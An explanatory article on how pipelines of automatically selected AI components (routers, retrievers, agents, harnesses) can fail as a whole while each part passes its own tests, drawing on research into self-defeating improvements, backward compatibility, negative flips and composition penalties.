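# System-level failures in pipelines of automatically selected AI components

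## Pipelines whose parts are chosen automatically

An AI pipeline is a set of components that together do one task, with some using the outputs of others. A component is any part that an engineer could swap for another, such as a model, a search tool or the prompt (the written instructions that a model receives). Many products that look like one model to their users are pipelines. Researchers also call them compound AI systems. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) adopts a 2024 definition by Matei Zaharia and colleagues, which describes such a system as one that tackles AI tasks with several interacting components. Software increasingly picks, tunes and replaces these components without a person deciding each case, often based on how well each one scores alone. The pipeline as a whole can then fail even though every component passes its checks.

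Saving money is a large part of why companies build pipelines. In *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems*, Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic (2026) compared pipelines with single models on object detection, question answering and mathematical reasoning. The pipelines came within 2.5 to 4 percentage points of the single models' accuracy, with up to 60% less delay and up to 71% lower cost. But building a pipeline requires many choices. Ten candidates for each of five components give 100,000 possible combinations, too many to try by hand, and changing even one model or setting can affect accuracy, delay and cost together.

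### A support assistant as an example

An online shop might use an assistant to answer its customers. A customer writes that a parcel never arrived and asks for a refund. A router, the component that chooses which model or server handles a request, sends the message to a cheap or an expensive writing model. A retriever searches the shop's help pages for passages about refunds, and the writing model drafts a reply from them. A tool caller looks up the order and prepares the payment. The last component is an agent, meaning a language model that works in steps, calling tools or other agents and acting on the results. This checking agent compares the draft with the passages and the order, then releases the draft or sends it back.

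Each of these has an obvious test of its own:

| Component | Job | Possible local metric |
|---|---|---|
| Router | Picks the writing model | Average cost per message at a given accuracy |
| Retriever | Finds help-page passages | Share of test questions for which it finds the right passage |
| Writing model | Drafts the reply | Quality rating on a fixed set of messages |
| Tool caller | Looks up orders, prepares refunds | Share of calls that run without an error |
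| Checking agent | Releases or returns the draft | Share of planted mistakes that it catches |

A local metric measures one component alone, while a system metric measures the whole pipeline's results, which here might be the share of customers whose problem the assistant resolves correctly.

The notation of Lee and colleagues helps show how a component's local test score and the system metric can diverge. Each component i computes an output Yᵢ = fᵢ(Xᵢ; Θᵢ), where Xᵢ is its input, made up of the outputs of the components that feed it, and Θᵢ is its settings, including model weights and prompts. The system metric is the average of μ(Φ(q), m) over many requests, where Φ(q) is the pipeline's final answer to request q and μ scores that answer against reference information m. A typical local test runs the component on a saved set of inputs, so Xᵢ stays fixed. In the running pipeline, Xᵢ changes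 whenever a person or program changes a component further up. The writing model's score on last month's passages is therefore weak evidence of how well it will reply when given the passages that a new retriever returns.

### How software picks the parts

Routers choose most often, once per request. *RouteJudge* (2026) describes several designs. Some routers compare a new request with earlier ones for which the candidate models have scores. Others learn to predict the quality and cost of each model's answer. A cascade calls a cheap model first and a stronger one only if the first answer looks inadequate. Many of the learned routers use the rule "choose the model with the highest predicted accuracy minus λ times predicted cost", where λ sets the weight given to cost.

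The commercial versions may not do this job well even by their own measure. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, tested six commercial routers in 14 settings on 800 questions. None beat a router that picks at random between two well-chosen models at the same average cost, and the worst fell 10.5 percentage points short. The one that came closest to matching this random router had the advantage of being fitted to the researchers' own training data.

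Part of their explanation is that the usual metric rewards odd routing. The strong model's advantage is largest on moderately hard questions. Both models tend to fail on the hardest ones, so a router gains little by sending those to the strong model. Long answers also cost more than short ones but count the same towards accuracy. When Wang and colleagues sent the strong model only the fifth of questions with the shortest expected answers, accuracy was 1.6 points lower than when they sent it the hardest fifth, at 1.5% of the price. A support assistant with such a router could use its best model for quick questions about opening hours and its cheapest for a long, complicated complaint, and still appear efficient. These tests show what kind of routing the metric rewards, but they used single questions with one model call each, so they don't show what happens to the components behind the router.

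Optimizers work more slowly, between releases or overnight. The one in *GEPA* (2025) revises a pipeline's prompts one at a time. A language model reads the record of a few runs, with scores and comments, and proposes a new prompt for one component. The optimizer tests the new prompt on a small batch of tasks and, if the score rises, on a larger set. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) examines this method alongside SkillOpt, which edits a document of instructions placed before the model's input and keeps an edit only if it raises the score on held-out tasks. Half of the 26 methods in the survey by Lee and colleagues can also change the pipeline's structure, for instance by adding components or changing the connections between them.

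Most of these optimizers tune against a score for the whole pipeline. This removes one source of trouble, but another remains because the score covers only the tasks in the tuning set. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA expanded an agent's prompt from 5 lines to 103 after a first phase of tuning and 195 after a second. The added text consisted of lessons about particular tasks, including what appeared to be hard-coded details of the tuning examples, and the tuned prompt transferred badly to new tasks. Similarly, a support assistant tuned on 200 old complaints could end up with a prompt full of rules about those complaints.

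A third kind of selection is failover, which means switching to a substitute when a component stops responding. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models through one interface, automatically switches between companies that host the same model. It favours hosts with no significant outage in the last 30 seconds, then weights the stable ones by the inverse square of price, so a host charging half as much gets four times the weight. The developer has to turn on switching to a different model, because OpenRouter considers this "a decision only you can make". LiteLLM, a tool for managing calls to many models, can similarly fall back to another group of models after a set number of failed retries. Nous Research's *Provider Routing* describes settings that let users of an agent product rank hosts by price, delay or throughput.

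According to OpenRouter's *Uptime Optimization*, the service routes requests based on response times, error rates and availability. These are sensible things to measure, but they describe individual components rather than the whole pipeline, and none measures whether an answer was right. If a pipeline's operator has enabled fallback to a second model, an outage can replace the model that writes the answers with one that nobody has tested with the agent that checks them.

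Finally, a vendor can change a component without the pipeline's owner doing anything. Developers can call OpenAI's models by a dated or numbered name, or by the name "chat-latest", which points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records a replacement of the model behind that name on 24 November 2026 and says that regular updates will follow; OpenAI had made another replacement on 7 October. The company announces these changes and recommends other models for production use, but the request that the pipeline sends stays the same, so an owner who doesn't read the changelog gets no signal from the pipeline's own software. An improved model also may not improve the pipeline. A developer in the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model* quotes advice from OpenAI's GPT-4 era that most metrics had improved with an update but some tasks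 might get worse, which was the stated reason for letting customers stay on a fixed version.

### Multiplied errors and emergent failures

Long pipelines fail more often than short ones because each added step is another chance to fail. Suppose that each of the assistant's five steps succeeds 95% of the time, that the steps fail independently, and that one failure spoils the result. Then the whole pipeline succeeds with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Under these assumptions, the component scores are enough to predict the pipeline's success rate.

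If the steps don't fail independently, the pipeline's success rate can still be predicted to lie between 75% and 95%. This assumes that each step keeps its 95% success rate inside the pipeline and that the pipeline succeeds exactly when all five steps do. The rate is 95% if all five steps fail on the same requests, and 75% if no two steps fail on the same request, because their 5% failure rates then add up to 25%.

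An emergent failure breaks one of those conditions. It is a failure of the whole pipeline that can occur while every component meets its local metrics, and that the component scores do not predict. Suppose an optimizer changes the retriever to return twenty passages instead of five. The retriever's metric improves because the results now include the right passage more often, but the extra passages also include last year's refund policy. The writing model, whose tests all used five passages, quotes the old deadline. The tool caller prepares a refund under the wrong terms, and the call runs without an error. The checking agent compares the reply with the passages, finds the deadline there and releases the reply. The customer gets the wrong answer, although no component's metrics show a problem. The change to the retriever is a self-defeating improvement, meaning a change that improves one component's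 local metric but makes a component that depends on it worse.

Mogul, in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* (2006), used "emergent" for behaviour that is not easily predictable from the behaviour of a system's components. Rushby, in *Emergent Misbehavior* (2013), asked whether such failures are emergent or just unexpected. He thought they were probably just unexpected, but still saw some use in treating them as a different kind of failure. For pipelines, it is enough to call them unexpected. The claim is only that five separate tests would not have caught the wrong refund, while running the whole assistant on that complaint and checking the answer against the current policy would have.

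### Where the idea comes from

Engineers had this problem well before language models. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) described it from experience at Google under the slogan "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In its example, a model takes many input signals, and if the distribution of one changes, the weight the model should give to all the others may change too.

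Several of their cases fit today's pipelines closely. If one system supplies a signal with a consistent error, a second system may learn to compensate for it. If the first system's maintainers then correct the error without announcing it, the second system gets worse because it is still compensating. A product that combines the answers of several models relies on the models making different mistakes, so improving one model can lower the combined accuracy if its remaining mistakes coincide more with those of the others. Sculley and colleagues also described an "improvement deadlock", in which models correct the outputs of other models in a chain and improving any one of them harms the system. They argued from engineering experience and offered no controlled experiments, so the paper is good evidence about the mechanisms but weak evidence about how often they occur.

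Writing about AI safety in *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that advanced AI was more likely to arrive as a large collection of specialised services, some coordinating the others, than as the single agent pursuing its own goals that many researchers then pictured. He allowed that some configurations of well-optimised, stable components could show "problematic emergent behaviors of unexpected kinds", but thought these easier to avoid than the dangers of one self-modifying agent, partly because engineers can test both the components and the system. His optimism depends on someone running the system-level tests. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he later judged that the general model fitted events quite well, although language models were far from anything he had anticipated.

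Pipelines of this kind were already ordinary engineering when Zaharia and colleagues defined compound AI systems in 2024. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) criticizes developers for building and testing AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. It argues that a system can work as intended locally while contributing to serious harm across a network. In one of the paper's experiments, the now long-outdated GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles and answered factual questions about each version. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. A steady loss of roughly 6% per rewrite would produce that drop, so the result may show only that small losses compound. This is a useful warning about long chains, but weaker support for the idea that whole systems fail in ways that tests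 of their parts would miss.

### What cloud outages can add

Some of the evidence on automatic selection comes from cloud computing, where operators let software reroute traffic, replace servers and switch to backups long before anyone ran agents at scale. Many failures there have little to do with what the components compute. A retry adds load whether the server returns a web page or a paragraph of advice, so an agent service could in principle suffer a metastable failure, a breakdown that sustains itself after its trigger has ended. For the same reason, it makes sense to try chaos engineering on agent pipelines, which means causing faults on purpose to see whether the whole system's normal output holds. Lessons from cloud outages about overload and switching should carry over to AI pipelines better than lessons about detection. A crashed server or a timed-out request usually produces an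 error that other software can count, and failover relies on those counts. A writing model that quotes last year's refund deadline still responds promptly, with fluent prose and a success code. However, a database can also return stale data without an error, and a model can go offline.

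## A better component that makes the whole worse: an object-detection experiment

The example of the higher-scoring retriever that spoiled a customer's refund was invented. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) measured a real case, in which a more accurate model for judging distance made a vision system worse at finding cars and pedestrians. They also analyzed where the extra error can come from, and their analysis applies to other kinds of pipeline too.

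### What counts as self-defeating

Wu and colleagues treat a system as a graph in which each node is a model. An arrow from model v to model w means that w takes v's output as input, so v is upstream and w is downstream. Each model has its own test set and its own loss, a number that is lower when the model's outputs are better.

Wu and colleagues count an improvement to v as self-defeating only if w still has a higher loss than before, even after an engineer retrains w on the improved v's outputs. This excludes the many downstream models that would do badly at first on a new kind of input but recover after retraining.

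### Three places for error to grow

Compare four losses on the downstream task, each averaged over the cases that the downstream model will meet:

- L₀ is the lowest loss that any model could reach from the raw input.
- L₁ is the lowest loss that any downstream model could reach from the output of v alone.
- L₂ is the lowest loss that a downstream model of the chosen type could reach from that output, given unlimited training data.
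- L₃ is the loss of the w that training actually produces from the available data.

Each line adds a restriction, so no loss in the list is lower than the one before it. The gap between the actual system and the ideal one then splits into three parts, none of them negative:

L₃ − L₀ = (L₁ − L₀) + (L₂ − L₁) + (L₃ − L₂)

The difference L₁ − L₀ is the upstream error, which comes from information that v loses. L₂ − L₁ is the approximation error, which arises when v keeps the information but the chosen type of downstream model can't use it. L₃ − L₂ is the estimation error, which comes from limited training data. The equation doesn't include the test loss of v, which often falls together with the upstream error but doesn't have to.

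The online shop example shows how each part might rise. Suppose an upstream model estimates how many days late a parcel is, and the shop tests it by its average error in days. A downstream model decides on refunds, which the shop owes for parcels more than 14 days late. The old estimator always overestimates by five days, so its average error is five days. The system still gets every refund right, because the downstream model has learned to approve refunds when the estimate is above 19.

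Now the shop switches to an estimator that rounds the true delay to the nearest whole week. The average error falls below two days. But parcels that are 14 and 15 days late both get the estimate 14, and the downstream model can't tell them apart however it is retrained, so the upstream error is no longer zero. Wu and colleagues call this cause loss mismatch, meaning that the upstream loss gives little weight to mistakes that do a lot of harm downstream.

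Upstream error can also rise because of distribution mismatch, where the upstream test set has a different mix of cases than the downstream model handles. Suppose an update raises a model's accuracy on domestic parcels from 80% to 90% but lowers its accuracy on overseas parcels from 80% to 60%. If nine in ten test parcels are domestic, the test score rises from 80% to 87%, but accuracy on the complaints falls from 80% to 66% if four in five of them are about overseas parcels.

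Approximation error can arise with an estimator that is exact except that it reports −1 for lost parcels. If one parcel in twenty is lost and those parcels average 40 days late, the average error is about two days, again better than five. The estimates still contain all the information needed for a correct decision. But a downstream model that can only learn a single cut-off can't approve both the delays above 14 and the −1s while rejecting the delays in between, as a slightly more flexible model could.

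Estimation error might rise if the new estimator gave the exact delay along with thirty other details of the parcel's journey. The downstream model would learn to ignore the extra details if it had unlimited examples, but with only fifty old complaints to train on, it may rely on a detail that happened to match the refunds in those fifty.

### When two upstream models depend on each other

Many components take input from several others. If u and v both feed w, the best choice of v depends on u, so Wu and colleagues split the upstream error once more. Write L₁(u, v) for the lowest loss that any downstream model could reach from the outputs of both, and v\* for the version of v that would work best alongside the current u. Then:

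L₁(u, v) − L₀ = [L₁(u, v) − L₁(u, v\*)] + [L₁(u, v\*) − L₀]

The first bracket is the upstream compatibility error, the extra error from using the actual v instead of its ideal version, v\*. Replacing u can change v\* while v stays the same, so the compatibility error can grow even though the new u is better on its own.

Replacing a component with a better one can make the whole system worse if the old component's errors cancelled out another's. Suppose two models, u and v, estimate a parcel's delay, and whenever u is some number of days too high, v is the same number too low, so their average is exactly right. If the shop replaces u with a model whose errors are smaller but unrelated to v's, no combination of the two estimates will be exact any more.

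An improvement can also remove information by making one model a copy of another. Suppose 50 of 100 refund claims are fraudulent. Model v flags 40 of them, u flags only the 10 that v misses, and neither flags an honest claim. A downstream model w that rejects every flagged claim gets all 100 right, although u alone gets only 60 right. The shop then replaces u with a model that flags exactly the same claims as v. The new u gets 90 right, but the system's score drops from 100 to 90. Sculley and colleagues had warned about this problem from experience. Retraining w doesn't help, because its inputs no longer distinguish the other 10 fraudulent claims from the honest ones.

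Wu and colleagues expect such overlaps when models predict related things. They give the example of two advertising models, one predicting clicks and the other purchases. A purchase can only follow a click, so the predictions may be correlated.

### The stereo-camera experiment

The vision system in the experiment estimates distance using two cameras mounted side by side. An object appears at slightly different horizontal positions in the two images, and the shift, measured in pixels, is its disparity. Nearer objects have larger disparities. An object with disparity d is at depth z = C/d, where C is a constant that depends on the cameras.

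A neural network called PSMNet estimates the disparity of every pixel. A fixed program converts the disparities into a 3D point cloud similar to a laser scanner's. Two detectors then use the point cloud and the images, one to find cars and the other to find pedestrians. Wu and colleagues built two versions of each detector, one using Point-RCNN and one using Frustum PointNet, and ran everything on KITTI, a standard collection of driving scenes.

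The experiment used two versions of PSMNet, one trained to minimise average depth error and the other to minimise average disparity error. The local metric was disparity error on test images, where the disparity-trained model did better, at 1.21 against 1.28. Detectors were trained on the output of each model.

The table gives the detectors' average precision in three dimensions, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when they find more of the real objects with fewer false alarms. A detection counts only if the predicted box overlaps the real one by at least 70% for cars or 50% for pedestrians. The last column shows the detectors' scores with the true disparities.

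| Detector | Depth-trained model | Disparity-trained model | True disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

Three of the four detectors did worse with the better upstream model, and the fourth did equally well with either. When Wu and colleagues scored the same detections in bird's-eye view, all four did worse with the better model.

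The formula for depth explains most of the result for cars. A small disparity error δ shifts the estimated depth by about z²δ/C, so the same disparity error produces a depth error sixteen times as large at 40 metres as at 10. Training on depth error therefore favours accuracy on distant objects, while training on disparity error favours near ones. The measurements fit this explanation. The disparity-trained model had the lower disparity error within 20 metres (1.21 against 1.32) but the higher one between 20 and 40 metres (1.20 against 1.11), and the gap beyond 40 metres was similar. Most cars in the data are fairly far away, and the test for cars is strict. A box of the right size for a four-metre car fails if it is off by more than about 70 centimetres along the car's length.

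Wu and colleagues attribute the drop for cars to upstream error caused by loss mismatch. The mismatch is clear, but "upstream error" is a slightly loose label. By their description, the detectors also receive the original images, and an ideal detector could recover the depths from those. Under the strict split, the drop would then be approximation or estimation error.

The pedestrian results need a different explanation, because the test covered only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the disparity-trained model was more accurate. The detectors had learned from pedestrians at every distance, and Wu and colleagues suspected that the distant ones, which were now noisier, made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. To check this, they removed pedestrians beyond 20 metres from the training set. The disparity-trained model then scored higher with both detectors, by 34.20 to 30.53 with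 Point-RCNN and by 46.14 to 44.10 with Frustum PointNet.

That is good evidence for their explanation, although the fix was only partial. With Point-RCNN, the new depth model and the new training set together only got back to roughly the old pair's 34.42. With Frustum PointNet, they gained about three points. Cars were still detected better with the depth-trained model, so no single depth model suited both detectors. Training the whole system jointly doesn't always solve the problem either, because two downstream tasks can require conflicting changes to a component they share.

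### How far the result reaches

Much of the result depends on which metric defined "better". A team that had compared the two models by their error in metres would probably have preferred the depth-trained one and kept it. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that improving a component in every respect can make the whole system worse. It is still relevant to automatic selection, because an optimizer that ranks components by one local metric would have picked the wrong model here.

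The drops for cars are also small, about one point each, and the table gives only one score per configuration, with no measure of variation between training runs. The seven-point drop for pedestrians with Point-RCNN is much harder to attribute to chance.

Wu and colleagues say that upstream improvements often help, and in their experiment, replacing the estimated disparities with true ones raised the detectors' scores by 19 to 28 points. They showed that self-defeating improvements can occur in a realistic system, but not how often they do.

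The experiment probably understates the problem in one respect, because Wu and colleagues retrained the detectors after every upstream change. A company that buys its models from a vendor often can't retrain anything, so its system breaks more easily. A new version can make the system worse just by being different from the old one. Fine-tuning a purchased model may not fully solve this. In the formal model in *AI Supply Chains* (2025), a constraint set by the upstream developer limits what the downstream developer can achieve.

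### Backward compatibility

Researchers had studied updates without retraining for some years as backward compatibility, meaning that a new version keeps working where the old one did. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) examined an image-captioning system with three components. A visual detector listed words for the contents of a picture, a language model wrote captions from those words alone, and a third component picked the best caption. The researchers paid people to correct one component's output, ran the rest of the pipeline on the corrected version, and had people rate the resulting captions.

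People found the original captions satisfactory for 57.8% of 1,000 images. Correcting the objects in the detector's word list raised this to 69.1%, but correcting the activities lowered it to 57.1%. That drop is only seven images and could easily be noise. Individual cases are more convincing. In one picture, of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. Correcting the list made the caption worse, because the language model assigned a low probability to a bear with glasses and produced a caption about a person instead. Correcting all three components together raised satisfaction to 86.9%, so the later components had been limiting the benefit of the earlier fixes.

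*An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) proposes two scores for a model update. The first is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. The second is the share of the new model's mistakes that the old model also made, which matters because a downstream component may already have ways of handling old mistakes. The paper also reports that even retraining on identical data can introduce new errors. In pairs of simple credit-risk models that differed only in their random seed, average accuracy was 70.5% for both models, but the second got 5.5% of the first one's correct answers wrong.

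They also simulated a pipeline for catching fraudulent receipts. A text-recognition model reads company names, and a hand-written list catches fakes such as "Nlke". The update used five times as much training data, but with labels for similar-looking characters swapped in 25% of cases, as might happen with careless human labelling. Accuracy across all characters rose from 64% to 77%, but accuracy on the digit zero fell from 89% to 10%. The list only works if the model reads every character of a name correctly, so the chance of missing a fake is one minus the product of the character accuracies. For "Nlke", that chance rose from 55% to 86.4%. Srivastava and colleagues aimed the noise at characters that the list depends on, so the result shows how an average can hide a sharp drop on particular characters but is weak evidence of how often this happens.

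People can depend on a component's old behaviour in the same way. In the user studies in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), people worked with a classifier whose accuracy rose from 80% to 85% halfway through. Team performance fell when the update introduced errors that people hadn't learned to expect.

### Recent updates to retrievers and language models

More recent work counts negative flips, cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) defines the negative flip rate as the share of the old version's correct answers that flip, which is one minus the first of Srivastava and colleagues' scores. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) points out that updates tend to fix some cases and break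 others, so the number of cases fixed overstates the net gain.

In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) measured negative flips for retrievers. They replaced BM25, a long-established word-matching method, with each of three neural retrievers on three sets of questions. Every replacement found relevant passages for more questions overall. But with ten passages retrieved per question, each failed on between 1.9% and 12.4% of the questions for which BM25 had found a relevant passage.

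Most of these losses did no further harm. On one question set, Irankhah and Arif gave the old and new passages to a small language model without retraining it. Among the questions that a new retriever had broken, 15% to 21% went from a right answer to a wrong one, compared with 1% to 7% in a group where both retrievers had succeeded. The language model had already been getting most of the broken questions wrong. The damage came to about half a percent or less of the questions for which BM25 had found relevant passages, while each new retriever found relevant passages for a net gain of about 600 of the 7,405 questions. Most owners would accept that trade unless the lost questions were the important ones.

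Language-model updates can have much larger effects when the prompt stays fixed. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compares human grades of how relevant passages are to search queries with grades from successive versions of several models. One of the two existing prompting methods it uses asks for a grade directly, while the other has the model check the passage against a list of questions and derives the grade from the results. Moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut exact agreement with the human grades from 55.80% to 35.63% with the direct prompt, but raised it from 38.95% to 45.06% with the question list. A vendor that tested only one of these methods would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other, much as with the cars and the nearby pedestrians. Yu and colleagues deliberately kept the prompts fixed, so the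 drop shows what happens when a team updates the model but not the prompt. A rewritten prompt might recover some of the lost agreement.

### Reducing the breakage

A developer who controls the training can penalize the new model more heavily for mistakes on examples the old model got right. Srivastava and colleagues tested a method in which the training loss on each example is L, plus λL if the old model got that example right, so a larger λ gives more weight to keeping old successes. This improved both accuracy and compatibility in their image-recognition test, but didn't fully protect the categories with noisy labels. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) lists other approaches from the literature, including distillation (training the new model partly to imitate another model's outputs) and combining several models.

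Wu and colleagues suggest limiting what a downstream component can come to depend on. For example, developers could calibrate every version of a model so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. They offer this as an idea for future work, and it would not restore information that an upstream model has discarded.

Keeping the old component alongside the new one needs no retraining. Irankhah and Arif merged the rankings of BM25 and a neural retriever while still returning ten passages. In one case this cut broken questions from 97 to 23, but it also cut the net gain in questions served from 1,177 to 873. On another question set, alternating between the two rankings reduced breakage and increased the net gain for all three neural retrievers, so whether reducing breakage lowers the net gain depends on the data.

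A pipeline could also send only the risky requests back to the old model. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs of a negative flip in six pairs of old and new language models. No signal was best on every task. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same answer helped more often on harder mathematics and code. Many of these signals require access to a model's internals, which vendors of closed models usually don't provide. The old model also has to remain available.

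## Choosing a model for each step of a language-model pipeline

A team that builds a pipeline has to choose a model for every step, and testing every combination is usually impractical. With ten candidates for each of five steps, there are 100,000 combinations. Choosing each step's model separately takes 50 tests, but it is only sure to give the best pipeline if the best model for one step doesn't depend on the models used in the others.

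### Two steps and two models

Suppose the online shop's assistant calls a language model in two steps. The reader step takes notes on the order record and the help pages, and the writer step drafts the reply from those notes. Models A and B can each do either step. The table gives invented figures for the share of customers' problems that each pairing resolves correctly.

| | Writer A | Writer B |
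|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 70% | 60% |
| Reader B | 55% | 85% |

Model A takes short notes and writes well from them. Model B takes long, structured notes, which it uses well but model A often misreads.

The shop starts with model A in both steps, which gives a score of 70%. Changing only the reader lowers the score to 55%, and changing only the writer lowers it to 60%. A search that changes one step at a time and keeps only improvements therefore stays at this local optimum, 15 points below the best pair.

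Choosing models by local metrics works even worse here. Suppose the shop scores readers by the share of relevant facts in their notes, and B wins. It scores writers on saved notes from the current reader, and A wins. Combining reader B with writer A gives 55%, the worst result in the table.

The two changes interact, meaning their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The separate effects are −15 and −10 points, which predicts 45% for the pair, but the actual figure is 85%. This interaction misleads the search because it reverses the ranking of the readers, with B the worse reader next to writer A and the better one next to writer B. If B were the better reader with either writer, by 5 points with one and 20 with the other, the changes would still interact, but the shop would pick the right reader.

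### Gains that shrink when combined

Researchers have mostly measured the milder kind of interaction, in which improvements still help but add up to less than expected. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, studied pipelines that retrieve documents and answer questions from them. The pipelines had eight stages with two to five options each, giving 30,720 combinations. They estimated that running them all would cost more than $600,000 in model calls alone, so they planned an informative subset of 242 and ran 167.

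One metric was NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. The baseline pipeline scored 0.412. The three largest separate gains came from adding a model that reorders the results, switching off a step that favours varied results, and adding document information to each passage. Summing these gains gives a predicted rise of 46.6%, to about 0.60, but the pipeline that combined the three changes gained 17.2%, reaching about 0.48. That was only 28% of the gain predicted by summing the results for all five techniques that had helped separately. Across 17 combinations, the shortfall from the predicted gain, or composition penalty, ranged from 7% to 72% of the prediction, with a median of 41%.

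Levy and colleagues think the techniques' effects partly overlap. The reordering model already filters out some of the results that switching off the variety step would have removed, so the second change has fewer left to remove.

Some of the penalty may come from other differences between the pipelines. The researchers picked the combined pipeline as a complete configuration for its overall results, so it may differ from the baseline in more than the three techniques. The retrieval test also used only 93 queries. The combined pipeline still gained 17.2%, so a team that adopted all three techniques based on separate tests of each would have ended up with a better pipeline, though the improvement would have been smaller than it expected.

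Two other results from the study matter more for selection because the ranking of options changed. Some choices that improved retrieval made the answers less faithful to the retrieved documents. The design that led on small collections was already behind at 25,000 documents and trailed by 13.7% at 200,000.

The study also shows that it is hard to avoid testing components separately. Levy and colleagues dropped 63 planned runs that used GraphRAG, which adds a graph of people, places and other entities to the index, after they tested it on its own and found no effect on retrieval. They would have missed any benefit that GraphRAG had only alongside certain other components.

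Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, found a composition penalty in a coding agent. They used an optimizer to edit the agent's harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code around its model. Ten rounds of edits raised the agent's success rate on 89 command-line tasks from 69.7% to 77.0%. They then added each part of the final harness separately to the original harness. The table shows the change in percentage points, with the sums calculated from their results.

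| Part added | All 89 tasks | 55 medium tasks | 30 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | +5.6 | +5.4 | +11.6 |
| Tools | +3.3 | +9.1 | −5.0 |
| Control code | +2.2 | +3.6 | −1.7 |
| System prompt | −2.3 | 0.0 | −5.0 |
| Sum of the four | +8.8 | +18.1 | −0.1 |
| All four together | +7.3 | +10.0 | +1.6 |

Lin and colleagues point out that the gains from the three helpful parts add up to 11.1 points, while the full harness gained only 7.3. But the full harness also includes the new system prompt, which lowered the score when tested alone. Counting the prompt reduces the gap to 1.5 points, little more than one task. The medium tasks are better evidence of a penalty for combining the parts, since the predicted gain there was 18.1 points and the actual gain was 10.0.

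On the hard tasks, memory alone reached 63.3% and the full harness only 53.3%. Lin and colleagues think several parts pushed the agent towards the same checks, which used up its time. Adding up the parts' separate effects predicts the result about as well, since each of the other three parts lowered the hard-task score by itself. The optimizer kept those three parts because it was maximising an average dominated by medium tasks. It also identified in advance only 11% of the tasks that its edits broke, about twice the rate expected by chance.

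### Changing the model inside an agent

Developers often build a harness around one model's behavior, so a new model may work poorly with it. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy et al., 2025) tested 57 agents on scientific research tasks. One was ReAct, a simple general agent that alternates between reasoning and calling tools. Replacing OpenAI's o3 with the newer GPT-5 raised ReAct's overall score from 39.4% to 44.0%.

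Three specialised agents did worse with GPT-5 than with an earlier model. Scores fell from 87.7% to 85.9% for an agent that answers research questions, from 31.1% to 29.6% for one that analyses data, and from 16.3% to 13.5% for one that runs experiments in code. This is weak evidence, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap partly for the first agent and heavily for the other two. Another specialised agent, which builds tables comparing papers, did best with GPT-5.

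A clearer reversal appears elsewhere in the same results. Smolagents Coder is another general agent, one that acts by writing code. On the coding tasks, the two general agents ranked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 in opposite orders:

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 46.2% ± 6.6 | 55.0% ± 7.0 |
| Smolagents Coder | 39.6% ± 5.8 | 30.9% ± 4.2 |

GPT-5 was 8.8 points better in ReAct and 8.7 points worse in Smolagents Coder, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. A team that used Smolagents Coder for coding would have been right to reject GPT-5, but wrong to reject it for ReAct as well. Even so, a team could start from any combination in the table and reach ReAct with GPT-5 by changing one component at a time and keeping each change that improved the score. Bragg and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that OpenAI may have tuned GPT-5 for ReAct-style work.

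Some harnesses transfer well between models. Lin and colleagues moved theirs from GPT-5.4 to three models from other developers without changing it, and it raised their success rates by 5.1 to 10.1 points. But it helped less when they kept GPT-5.4 and changed only its reasoning setting. The gain was 7.3 points at the setting used during tuning and 2.3 points at the settings above and below it. The researchers attribute the smaller gains to step and time limits that suited the original setting.

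A bigger model can also lower the score of a team of models. In *SAT*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained teams of three small models by updating one member at a time and limiting how far each update could change its behaviour. They proved that a stronger member improves a lower bound on the team's progress, but a better bound doesn't guarantee a better score. When they replaced one of three Qwen models with a Llama model twice its size and continued training, the team's average score on three benchmarks fell from 56.5 to 55.9. A still larger Gemma model raised it to 59.7.

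The drop of 0.6 is small and has no reported margin of error. It's also unclear whether the Llama model was any stronger. The main results table in *SAT* shows a much lower score for an all-Llama team than for an all-Qwen team, but the text reverses the two scores. Training the mixed team from scratch gave 55.5, so the drop may come from the Llama model itself rather than from a bad fit between old and new members.

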